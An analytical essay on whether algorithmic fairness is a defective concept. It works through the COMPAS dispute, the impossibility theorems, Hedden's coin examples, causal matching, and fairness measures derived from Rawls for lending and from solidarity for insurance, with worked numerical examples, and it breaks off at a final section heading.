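In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later records and concluded that the program was biased against Black people. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) reports their findings that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating, and that those who did reoffend were only about half as likely as their white counterparts to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe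 replied that its high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. A separate team of critics showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

Both sides reported correct numbers. A later reanalysis, *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024), found an FPR of about 49 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white ones. COMPAS missed about 29 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended and 49 percent of the white ones. The PPVs differed by only five percentage points. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that large gaps in the error rates remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

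### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova also proved that the gaps were no accident. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, so that p × N of them would reoffend. The model correctly flags TPR × p × N people and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. Since PPV is the share of flagged people who would reoffend, the model wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people for each one it flags correctly. Therefore

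FPR × (1 − p) × N = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR × p × N

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side. Groups with different base rates must then have different FPRs, unless the right-hand side is zero. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

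Suppose a court uses a model on two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent. The model's positive predictive value and true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| PPV | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| TPR | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
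| FPR | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. The court could equalize the false positive rates by flagging 12 more people in the other group who would not reoffend, but flags in that group would then be less reliable, with only 16 of 32 correct.

Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other measures, as *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows. When base rates differ, it is compatible with equalized odds only if TPR and FPR are equal. The model is then useless, because it flags the same share of people who would reoffend as of people who would not. Demographic parity is compatible with equal PPVs, but only if the TPRs differ in inverse proportion to the base rates. In the example, the court could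 flag 20 people in each group and be right about 16 in each. It would then catch 80 percent of reoffenders in one group and 32 percent in the other.

The conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity has two well-known exceptions. If base rates are equal, p/(1 − p) is the same for both groups and the conflict disappears. If prediction is perfect, PPV is 1 and FPR is zero in both groups. A model that never flags anyone wrongly but misses a fifth of reoffenders in each group also satisfies the identity with equal PPVs, TPRs and FPRs. But it fails the other half of predictive parity, because 10 of the 60 people it leaves unflagged in one group would reoffend, compared with 4 of 84 in the other. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, list one more exception for yes-or-no predictions, a model that is wrong about everybody, which is useless except perhaps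 with its predictions reversed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If scores are calibrated within each of two groups, the groups' average scores cannot match both among people who have the predicted outcome and among people who don't, unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

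### From conflict to defect

None of this mathematics mentions fairness. An argument that the concept is defective has to add several steps:

1. A model is fair only if it satisfies equalized odds, and only if it satisfies predictive parity.
2. No useful model can satisfy both when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.
3. Base rates usually differ and prediction is nearly always imperfect, so hardly any model can be fair.
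4. A concept with requirements that cannot be met together is inconsistent.
5. An inconsistent concept needs revision.

The second step is a theorem that applies when prediction is imperfect and base rates are unequal. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, by Erman, Furendal and Möller, treats these two conditions as background facts, and both are common enough in courts and credit markets to support the third step.

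The fourth step is weaker than it looks. The two requirements can both be met when base rates are equal, so they do not contradict each other and are incompatible only under certain facts. Someone who promises to meet two friends at noon in different towns will have to break a promise, but nobody concludes that the concept of a promise is inconsistent. Several researchers have read the theorems this way, as proof that anyone who uses predictions faces a dilemma and can at best trade off one kind of unfairness against another.

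A defender of the argument could say instead that a concept meant to guide decisions is defective if nothing in ordinary life satisfies it. That is more plausible, but it judges the concept by how well it serves its purpose. The argument was attractive because it seemed to avoid the question of what fairness is for, and this version has to answer that question. The last step of the argument also has exceptions. For example, physicists gave up absolute simultaneity a century ago, but people still use the concept to arrange meetings.

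### Coins and people

Philosophers have mostly attacked the first step. Demographic parity is the easiest measure to reject as a necessary condition for fairness, because even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that none, except possibly calibration, is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair.

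Hedden imagines that each person receives a coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm gives each person the number on their coin as a risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact, and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

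Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B contains 10 with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, there are 10 heads among the 20 people in each room, so even the base rates are equal. The measures still come out like this:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
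| TPR | 9 of 10 = 90% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| FPR | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

The algorithm satisfies only calibration, and violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. This happens because most coins in room A are clear cases, while those in room B are close to even, so the algorithm makes more mistakes in room B. Hedden thinks calibration may be necessary for fairness because, without it, the same score would be evidence of different things depending on a person's group.

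An obvious objection is that people are not coins, and Hedden concedes that race and gender, unlike his rooms, have a history of oppression and influence both what people do and what an algorithm can observe about them. He answers that one fair case that violates a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. He also extends the example from coins to any behavior, such as defaulting on a loan, and to any calibrated algorithm. If someone then assigns the borrowers to rooms at random, the measures may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

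This second version removes the coins but keeps the random rooms, and much of the reply concerns the rooms. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a co-author of one response to Hedden grants that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system, but holds that they may be necessary for some of the systems most widely used today. An account by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, would support this. On their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. Nobody in room B is disadvantaged, so the coin case is not a counterexample to their view.

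Chouldechova's work helps explain why error rates might matter more for defendants than for coin holders. Suppose the court in the earlier example adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone the model flags. People who would not reoffend then serve an extra 2.4 months on average in the group with an FPR of 20 percent, and 0.6 months in the group with an FPR of 5 percent. The 1.8-month gap equals the difference in FPRs multiplied by the penalty. Hedden would say that any unfairness here may lie in the sentencing policy or in society, and that the remedy may be to change those and leave the predictions alone. This distinction is useful to someone deciding what to fix, but less so to a defendant, who experiences the model and the policy as one decision.

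Hedden's case therefore refutes the first step as a general claim about fairness. A narrower version survives, in which equalized odds is necessary when a decision burdens a group disadvantaged by past injustice. But to argue from this version that the concept is defective, someone would also have to show that predictive parity or calibration is necessary in those cases, and even calibration is open to doubt. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A score that means the same for Black and white defendants may mean different things for young and old ones, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group.

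Even if calibration is the only statistical criterion we keep, it can conflict with other kinds of requirements. In one of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, and all anyone knows is that coins in room A land heads 10 percent of the time and those in room B 30 percent. A calibrated algorithm then has to take into account which room people are in, which violates the popular idea that fair predictions ignore group membership. Hedden is inclined to give up that idea. So although Hedden rejects nearly all the statistical criteria, he still has to choose between plausible demands of fairness.

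### Tests of fairness rather than definitions

The argument also assumes that a conflict between measures is a conflict within the concept. Chouldechova herself warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Van Nood and Yeomans (2021), in *Fairness as Equal Concession*, survey four families of measures, including equal error rates and calibration, and suggest treating them as ways to operationalize one old idea, "treat like cases alike". One concept can have several measures. A doctor may judge a patient's health by blood pressure and by how easily the patient climbs stairs, but when the two disagree, she doesn't conclude that the concept of health is inconsistent.

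The COMPAS dispute fits this description quite well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both sides could appeal to the same maxim. ProPublica asked whether people who behaved alike, such as defendants who did not reoffend, had received the same ratings. Northpointe asked whether people who had received the same rating behaved alike. They disagreed about which similarity matters, and the maxim does not specify this. The encyclopedia also quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu's objection that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

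In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) try to state the common idea precisely. Drawing on Aristotle, they hold that fairness requires treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Each person i has a worthiness w(i), which measures whatever makes people equal or unequal for the task, such as income for taxation or the probability of reoffending for pretrial release. A treatment t(i) is fair if t(i) = s(w(i)), where s is a rule that never reverses the order of people's worthiness. In their view, only actions toward people can be unfair, so a model is at most a source of unfairness. Society has to choose w, s, and which attributes, such as ethnicity, should not count against people. The definition is consistent because every dispute about fairness becomes a dispute about these choices.

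Despite that consistency, Van Nood and Yeomans do not accept "treat like cases alike" as an adequate conception of fairness. They point out that Aristotle used different standards of likeness for distributing honors, correcting injuries and exchanging goods. Someone who already knows which standard applies learns nothing from the maxim, and anyone else learns only that unequal treatment needs a justification. Van Nood and Yeomans prefer to think of fairness as a matter of whether the people in a shared arrangement have given up about the same amount.

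So the concept's weakness is that it is incomplete. If one function of "fair" is to settle disputes, the concept did not do this for ProPublica and Northpointe, since both could cite it. Designers can respond by making fairness more definite for a particular purpose, without having to show that the ordinary concept contradicts itself.

### Comparing matched groups

Another response keeps both measures but changes the groups on which analysts calculate them. In the philosophy doctoral thesis *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) modifies equalized odds and predictive parity using matching, a method for drawing causal conclusions from non-experimental data. Researchers who compare patients who chose a treatment with patients who did not may find differences caused by age or earlier illness rather than the treatment. To avoid this, they select patients from the two groups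 who are similar in these characteristics, known as covariates. Similarly, if defendants in two groups differ in age and criminal record, a gap between their error rates may reflect those differences and not the groups themselves.

Beigang's modified criteria therefore compare error rates and PPVs between matched groups. As Honenberger and colleagues describe the proposal, perfect matching on covariates should make the two criteria agree, so that a fair system passes both and an unfair one fails both to the same extent. The identity allows a system to pass both if the covariates account for the whole difference in base rates, because the matched groups then have equal base rates, which is the first exception to the conflict. But the identity alone does not show that an unfair system must fail both to the same extent.

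Some invented details about the two groups of 100 show how this works. Suppose that 70 people in the group with the 50 percent base rate have earlier convictions, and 50 of them would reoffend. In the other group, 28 people have earlier convictions, and 20 of them would reoffend. Nobody without a conviction would reoffend, and the model flags none of them. In both groups, then, five in seven people with convictions would reoffend.

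To match the groups, an analyst takes 28 people with convictions and 30 without from each group. If the selection is representative, each matched group of 58 contains 20 people who would reoffend. The model flags 16 of them, along with 4 people who would not reoffend. PPV and TPR are still 80 percent in both groups, and the FPR is now 4 of 38, or about 11 percent, in both. The model is therefore fair by all the modified criteria.

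Matching does not change the model's predictions. In the full groups, it still flags 20 percent of the harmless people in one and 5 percent in the other, and if a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, the average gap is still 1.8 months. The matching shows that this gap comes from the difference in convictions, and that the model treats people with the same record alike. Someone who thinks fairness concerns only how a model treats similar people will take this as good evidence that the model is fair. But ProPublica's complaint was about how often harmless Black and white defendants were labeled dangerous, and the matched figures do not answer it.

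The result also depends on the choice of covariates. If police patrol one group's neighborhoods more heavily, some of that group's extra convictions reflect the patrols rather than conduct, and matching on convictions hides that injustice. If the analyst leaves convictions out, the original gap returns. Matching presupposes a decision about which differences between groups a model may rely on, and that decision is part of deciding what fairness requires. Beigang's repair is therefore better seen as revising the tests than as revising fairness itself. It makes them better tests of one conception, on which a system is fair if group membership makes no difference once the relevant characteristics are equal.

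Perfect matches are also hard to find. Hedden's rooms contain none, because no coin in room A has the same label as a coin in room B. Honenberger and colleagues drew matched pairs from the COMPAS data, each with one Black and one white defendant of the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The combined gap in error rates exceeded the gap in PPVs by 0.37 in the full data and by 0.11 among the matched pairs. The difference in FPRs fell from 22 percentage points to 8, but Black defendants had the higher FPR in every dataset the researchers constructed.

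The result supports Beigang's prediction that matching brings the two measures closer together, and makes it harder to attribute the whole error gap to age or criminal record. But the matched defendants were an unusual selection. Only about 20 percent had more than one prior conviction, compared with 51 percent in the full data, and some records appeared up to seven times. Unrecorded characteristics may also explain some of the remaining gap.

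Other causal proposals use the same exception. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) shows that causal versions of equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold if group membership has no average effect on the outcome. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) adjusts the data to represent an imagined world in which group membership does not affect the outcome, so base rates are equal and the measures agree. A lender could estimate how many women would repay if past discrimination had not kept them poor, and lend on that basis, but some of those women would default in the actual world.

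Nielsen and Stewart avoid the conflict, even when base rates differ, by weakening calibration. Their criterion, Spanning, requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. In one of their examples, two groups have three people each, with one positive in the first group and two in the second. Every positive scores 2/3 and everyone else scores 1/3. The average scores of positives and of negatives are the same in both groups, as equalized odds requires for scores, and the base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 fall within the range of scores. The scores are not calibrated, since everyone who scores 2/3 is a positive. Spanning rules out a model that overestimates the risk of everybody in a group, but it is very easy to satisfy. A model that gives one member of each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1 meets it, whatever scores the rest get. Nielsen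 and Stewart accept that it is weak and do not offer it as sufficient for fairness.

### Did technology disrupt the concept?

Perhaps fairness was a serviceable concept until machine learning created problems for it. Hopster and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, use the term "conceptual disruption" for anything that calls a concept's meaning into question and may lead people to revise it. They distinguish gaps, where no existing concept fits a new technology; overlaps, where more than one may fit and people are unsure which is most suitable; and misalignments, where a concept seems to fit but using it expresses values that the community would reject on reflection.

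Mechanical ventilators produced a gap in the concepts of life and death by keeping some patients breathing after their brains had stopped working. Doctors could not say whether these patients were alive or dead. The new concept of brain death, with rules for treating such patients, gave doctors a clear answer again. The old concepts had not been faulty before ventilators existed. The revision only helped people keep drawing the distinctions they needed, which is a more modest aim than that of the reforms Haslanger and Manne propose.

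COMPAS fits this pattern less neatly. It did not create a new kind of case that people had no words for, and both sides in the dispute called things fair and unfair in familiar senses. It is closer to an overlap, because two ways of treating like cases alike both seemed to apply. But the technology did not create the conflict between them. As Hedden points out, the impossibility results hold for any predictions, including those of a judge who relies on experience. Calibration was already a standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing, where people argued about fair tests decades before COMPAS. The conflict was much easier to overlook when nobody could calculate a judge's false positive rate, but risk scores produced thousands of explicit predictions that outsiders could check against later events.

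Löhr (2023), in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, asks whether such episodes change concepts or only the ways people operationalize and apply them. He suggests looking at the inferences that connect concepts, whether or not any single concept has changed. This describes the effect of COMPAS better than talk of a broken concept. Before the theorems, it was natural to reason as follows:

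- A risk score means the same thing for both groups → neither group suffers more of the mistakes.

Chouldechova's identity shows that whenever base rates differ and the score is imperfect, we cannot infer that a score's errors fall equally on two groups from the fact that it is equally reliable for both. People who know this can no longer answer a complaint about who bears the errors by showing that the score is equally reliable. They can give up the inference without changing what they mean by "fair".

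## Deriving a fairness measure from a theory of justice

Giving up that inference does not settle which measure a lender should use. The lender could report every measure it can calculate, but it would still have to decide which gaps to accept. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, offer a way to justify that decision. They choose a conception of fairness by asking what the concept is for, and then derive a measure from that conception.

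### From concept to conception to measure

The first step uses Köhler and Veluwenkamp's idea of a normative function. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the most important function of fairness is to guide how people treat each other, in ways that promote social harmony and trust. The conception of fairness that best fulfills this function varies with the setting. It might stress consistent procedure in a court and equitable access to treatment in healthcare.

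In the second step, evaluators work out what the conception treats as morally important and break it into elements they can measure. If the conception is an equitable distribution of healthcare, access to medical resources clearly belongs in the measure. Patients' income may not belong, so evaluators who include it have to justify that choice. When there are several elements, evaluators also weight them and support the weights with evidence or argument.

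One conception of fairness is sometimes not enough. An employer who hands out jobs by lottery satisfies demographic parity, but the procedure ignores merit and seems far from fair. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would therefore split fairness into distributive fairness, which concerns who gets which benefits and burdens, and procedural fairness, which concerns how people reach the decision. Each of these sub-concepts would then have its own conception and measures.

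They need a test for when to split a concept, because anyone can invent a distinction. Their example of a useless distinction is between "a-justice", for decision procedures whose names begin with a to m, and "b-justice", for the rest. A useful split produces sub-concepts that have different functions and follow a regularity in the world. One sign of such a regularity is that describing the two parts separately is no more complicated than describing them together. For example, the animals with hearts are the same animals with kidneys, but the two organs do different jobs, so biologists can have a term for each group without complicating their description. Splitting justice by the alphabet makes the description longer and captures nothing new.

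Distributive and procedural fairness pass this test on most views. But if Rawls is right, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp read him, people have to judge a procedure by its outcomes and may not need a separate measure of procedure. Evaluators may therefore need a theory of justice before they can tell whether to split the concept, although they are supposed to use the split to decide which conceptions to look for. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp keep the two kinds of fairness separate because Rawls's theory is controversial. That seems right for the lender, since equal outcomes do not explain a refusal. Their suggested measure of procedural fairness in hiring, whether the people selected do the job well, has the same gap, because an employer could choose excellent staff and never explain a rejection.

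### What Rawls's theory implies for loans

To illustrate the second step, they use Buijsman's (2023) derivation in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, which starts from Rawls's two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged (the difference principle). Rawls was writing about the institutions of a whole society, but Buijsman argues that a bank can apply the principles too, because companies' decisions help shape society.

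The difference principle concerns how well off the worst-off are, not how far they are behind everyone else. Buijsman therefore looks for the kind of error that harms them most. In lending, he argues, that error is a loan the borrower cannot repay. If the positives are people who would repay, such a loan is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get loans. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that the bank should aim for equal false positive rates across groups. The same reasoning leads to a different measure in medical diagnosis. Buijsman expects a missed illness to do more harm than a false alarm, as long as doctors check the result before treating anyone, so he would equalize false negative rates.

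Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled how much harm a bad loan does. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If p is her chance of repaying, the expected change in her score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A borrower with a 90 percent chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, and one with a 60 percent chance loses 15.

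The bank has a stricter cutoff. In one simulation it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it profits only from borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore make no loan that lowers a borrower's expected score, but it will also refuse people whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 80 percent, who would gain from borrowing. A fairness rule can help these people get loans, but it can do harm if it also extends loans to people whose chance is below two thirds.

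The researchers ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into Black and white borrowers. They compared a bank that only maximizes profit with one that must also satisfy demographic parity and one that must also equalize true positive rates. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity made the bank lend so freely to Black applicants that their average score fell, but the other two policies did not lower it. When the ratio was ten to one, none of the three policies lowered the average. Liu and colleagues also proved that equalizing true positive rates can lower a disadvantaged group's average score under other conditions, so the simulations do not show that this measure is safe.

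Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite these results against demographic parity, then write that the disparity in defaults does not occur if the bank instead equalizes false positive rates, ideally at a low level. Liu and colleagues never simulated that policy. Their mathematics could probably be extended to cover it, but a small invented example shows that the claim is not always true. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and the bank lends only to those with a 90 percent chance of repaying.

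| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying | 40 | 80 |
| Applicants with a 60% chance of repaying | 60 | 20 |
| Would default | 4 + 24 = 28 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Would default and get a loan | 4 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 4 of 28 = 14% | 8 of 16 = 50% |

Group A is worse off, but it has the lower false positive rate because the bank already refuses most of its would-be defaulters. With four-to-one losses, the bank's cheapest way to equalize the rates is to lend to 25 more people in group A, all with a 60 percent chance of repaying. Ten of them default, which brings group A's false positive rate to 14 of 28. The group's total expected gain falls from 2,100 points to 1,725. Before the change, 10 percent of borrowers in each group defaulted. Afterwards, 14 of the 65 borrowers in group A default, or about 22 percent, so equalizing the false positive rates creates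 a disparity in default rates.

The bank could also equalize the rates by refusing about 57 good applicants in group B, which would help nobody in group A. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) raise it in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* as part of a broader argument that a measure may be a reasonable sign of fairness and still harm the people it should protect once developers force a model to satisfy it.

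### Equality or the position of the worst-off

The difference principle therefore does not directly support equal false positive rates, or any other equality between groups, in this case. Buijsman comes close to saying this. He criticizes an earlier attempt to turn the principle into a measure because it compares errors between groups and ignores absolute welfare, and the same criticism applies to equal false positive rates. He also notes that a bank could minimize false positives by making hardly any loans. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think that equal false positive rates will very likely maximize the welfare of the worst-off group. If the rates do not, they say, the bank should maximize that group's financial position, which is the original aim that the equality measure was substituting for.

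Liu and colleagues describe how a bank could pursue the aim directly, by maximizing the average score change in the disadvantaged group while keeping the bank's loss of profit below a set limit. The bank would lend to that group's applicants from the highest score down, and stop when the next loan is expected to lower the applicant's score or when it reaches the loss limit. An applicant with a 75 percent chance of repaying would get a loan because her score would rise by almost 19 points on average, even though the bank expects to lose money on her. The objective does not include the other group's results. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025 survey) makes the same distinction between Rawlsian fairness, which maximizes the outcomes of the worst-performing group, and group measures, which reduce disparities.

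Buijsman and Veluwenkamp have two reasons for keeping statistical measures anyway. One is that developers know how to build these measures into training, while a borrower's later finances are harder to include. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) reduces this difficulty by presenting a training method that needs no formula for how decisions affect people, only data on how earlier applicants fared after an existing model's decisions. The other is that a statistical measure separates the model's contribution from everything else that affects people's finances. That is a good reason to report false positive rates, but not to equalize them.

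Direct maximization requires knowing how loans affect people, which is the Rawlsian approach's greatest difficulty. The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the simulations also assume that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. If a refusal lowered the score by 15 points, perhaps because the applicant then turned to a more expensive lender, a loan would be the better option for anyone with more than a 60 percent chance of repaying. The 25 extra loans in the example would then not harm group A.

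Buijsman discusses a study of mortgage applications by Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am nuai, in which a correction for bias raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820, and the overall false positive rate rose by 362 percent. Under the difference principle, the smaller loans are acceptable if the group as a whole gains. But the study did not report how many of the newly approved Black applicants were false positives, so Buijsman can only say that a net loss is plausible. He accepts that no measure of welfare suits every case and suggests starting with the goods a system distributes, such as loans. He also thinks developers should look at the effects on people of low socio-economic status, whom fairness research often overlooks because it grew out of concerns about discrimination.

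Rawls supports equality more directly through fair equality of opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle. It requires that people's social background not affect their prospects of reaching desirable positions. Testing this exactly would require a causal model of how background affects each decision, and such models are rarely accurate enough. Buijsman therefore recommends demographic parity for decisions about access to positions, usually among people who are alike in relevant respects. He mainly has hiring and education in mind, but leaves it partly to organizations to decide which decisions the recommendation covers.

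A bank that lends for university fees could reasonably say that its loans govern access to positions. Rawls's theory would then suggest demographic parity, the measure that did harm in the simulations. Buijsman sensibly would have the bank check whether parity leaves the disadvantaged group better off. But the bank has to classify its loans before it can derive a measure from the theory, and it could choose the classification that suits it.

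### Sharing chance and sharing risk

*Fairness and Risk* (Baumann and Loi, 2023) derives a different measure for private insurance, starting from the purpose of insurance. Everyone who buys it agrees to share the cost of bad luck. Under chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the costs of whatever happens to them, so drivers without accidents pay for drivers with accidents. Under risk solidarity, people with different risks also share costs, so low-risk people subsidize high-risk people. Public health insurance often works this way, while private car insurance usually involves only chance solidarity.

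Suppose an insurer covers 100 city drivers, whose expected claims average 600 a year, and 100 rural drivers, whose expected claims average 400. Each group contains both high-risk and low-risk drivers. The premiums below leave out the insurer's costs and profit.

| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with expected claims of 700 | 75 | 25 |
| Drivers with expected claims of 300 | 25 | 75 |
| Average expected claims | 600 | 400 |
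| Average premium under risk solidarity | 500 | 500 |
| Average premium under chance solidarity | 600 | 400 |

Under full risk solidarity, every driver pays 500, and the average rural driver pays 100 more than her expected claims. Under chance solidarity, high-risk drivers pay 700 and low-risk drivers pay 300, wherever they live.

Demographic parity, which for insurance means equal average premiums, holds only under risk solidarity. Baumann and Loi reject it for private insurers by appealing to Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike, where like cases are people with the same risk. When groups differ in average risk, an insurer can equalize their average premiums either by charging people with the same risk different amounts, which violates the maxim, or by charging everybody the same. A single insurer in a competitive market could not maintain a uniform price, because low-risk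 clients would leave. If all 100 low-risk drivers left, the remaining drivers would have expected claims of 700 each, and a premium of 500 would no longer cover them. Unlike a private insurer, a state can prevent this by requiring people to take part.

Equalized odds would require that people with the same actual claims pay the same average premium in each group. Suppose every claim costs 10,000, so that 7 percent of high-risk drivers and 3 percent of low-risk drivers make one. Under chance solidarity, city drivers who make a claim have paid 650 on average, and rural drivers who make one have paid 475. These averages differ even though the insurer charged everyone according to risk, because a larger share of the rural claimants are low-risk drivers who were unlucky. Baumann and Loi consider equalized odds absurd as a test of premiums, because the purpose of insurance is to keep people's payments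 from depending on luck.

Predictive parity fits chance solidarity much better. If D is the premium and Y is the driver's claims, it requires that

E(Y | D = d, city) = E(Y | D = d, rural)

for every premium d. Under chance solidarity, drivers who pay 700 have expected claims of 700 in both groups, and drivers who pay 300 have expected claims of 300. With a uniform premium, people who pay 500 have expected claims of 600 in the city and 400 in the country, so the test fails. Chance solidarity is an arrangement among people with similar risks, and a shared premium shows whom the insurer has treated as similar. Predictive parity checks that these people really do bring the same average risk, whichever group they belong to.

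Baumann and Loi also defend the measure without assuming that premiums should match risks. They measure the benefit of insurance by the claims a client can expect the insurer to pay. If women and men both pay $800, but the men's expected claims are twice the women's, the men get twice as much for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same price.

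The measure is also practical. Nobody can observe an individual's risk, because the estimate depends on whether the insurer classes her by age, sex or some other characteristic. But an insurer can compare the average claims of many people who paid the same premium. Baumann and Loi did this with data on 678,013 motor liability policies. When they set premiums with a model that left out the car's age, predictive parity failed between owners of cars under ten years old and owners of older cars. Leaving a characteristic out of a model therefore does not guarantee predictive parity.

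An insurer can also pass the test while charging drivers with the same risk different premiums. Suppose it charges every city driver 600 and every rural driver 400. No premium is common to both groups, so the test has nothing to compare. But a low-risk city driver pays 200 more than a rural driver with the same risk, which violates Aristotle's maxim. Baumann and Loi acknowledge that premiums can satisfy predictive parity without matching individual risks, and they see promise in a stricter test that repeats the comparison within subgroups. That test would catch this case only if the insurer could identify the low-risk drivers. Predictive parity is thus a minimum requirement of chance solidarity, and an insurer that meets it may still price unfairly by the standard that justified the measure.

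### How much the derivations justify

Both derivations give reasons for a measure, which picking one from a list does not. But they are only as good as the conceptions of justice they start from. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that Buijsman does not defend his choice of Rawls and merely appeals to Rawls's influence. They add that Rawls argued for his principles by asking what people would accept if they did not know their own place in society, and they connect such acceptance with social harmony. That connection is too loose to single out Rawls, because the economist John Harsanyi began with people in the same kind of ignorance and concluded that they would want the highest average welfare, even if the worst-off did less well.

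Baumann and Loi have a firmer starting point, because the purpose of private insurance is more definite than social harmony. But they start from the function of an institution rather than the function of the concept of fairness, and they assume without argument that private insurers owe their clients no risk solidarity. People who want insurers to subsidize high-risk clients reject that assumption. *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* (2023), a short commentary on their work, links arguments like theirs to Robert Nozick's derivation of the minimal state. Nozick, one of Rawls's main opponents, objected to redistribution, so the two derivations may appeal to readers with different politics.

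The conceptions also conflict within a single domain. If the city drivers are among the worst-off people in society, the difference principle favors the uniform premium, which saves them 100 each on average, as long as the low-risk drivers stay in the pool. Chance solidarity favors premiums that follow risk. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recognize this conflict and tell evaluators to resolve it by returning to the function of fairness. But if that function is social harmony, the answer is unclear, because rural drivers may resent paying for other people's accidents and city drivers may resent paying more when many of them cannot afford to move.

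Even when evaluators agree on a conception of justice, they may need several measures. Fair equality of opportunity, for example, also calls for good schools and support for poorer applicants, which no statistic about a model's decisions covers. Evaluators who combine several elements into one score have to choose weights. Buijsman criticizes a scheme by Michele Loi and Markus Christen, which scores algorithms on six moral principles, because it gives no principled way to set the scores or the weights. His own later method has much the same problem, since it requires evaluators to justify their weights but does not explain how.

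Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect arguments about conceptions to remain difficult in practice. As a fallback, they propose that organizations state which conception they have adopted and why. Even this would improve on some proposed rules for insurers. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports a researcher's criticism that draft regulations in Colorado and New York required quantitative tests for unfair discrimination but did not define fairness. Under such rules, one insurer could test for equal average premiums and another for predictive parity, and both could call their prices fair. If each had to declare its conception, the city drivers could at least see that the second insurer had decided against risk solidarity, and could challenge that decision.

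## How the choice of prediction target settles what counts as fair

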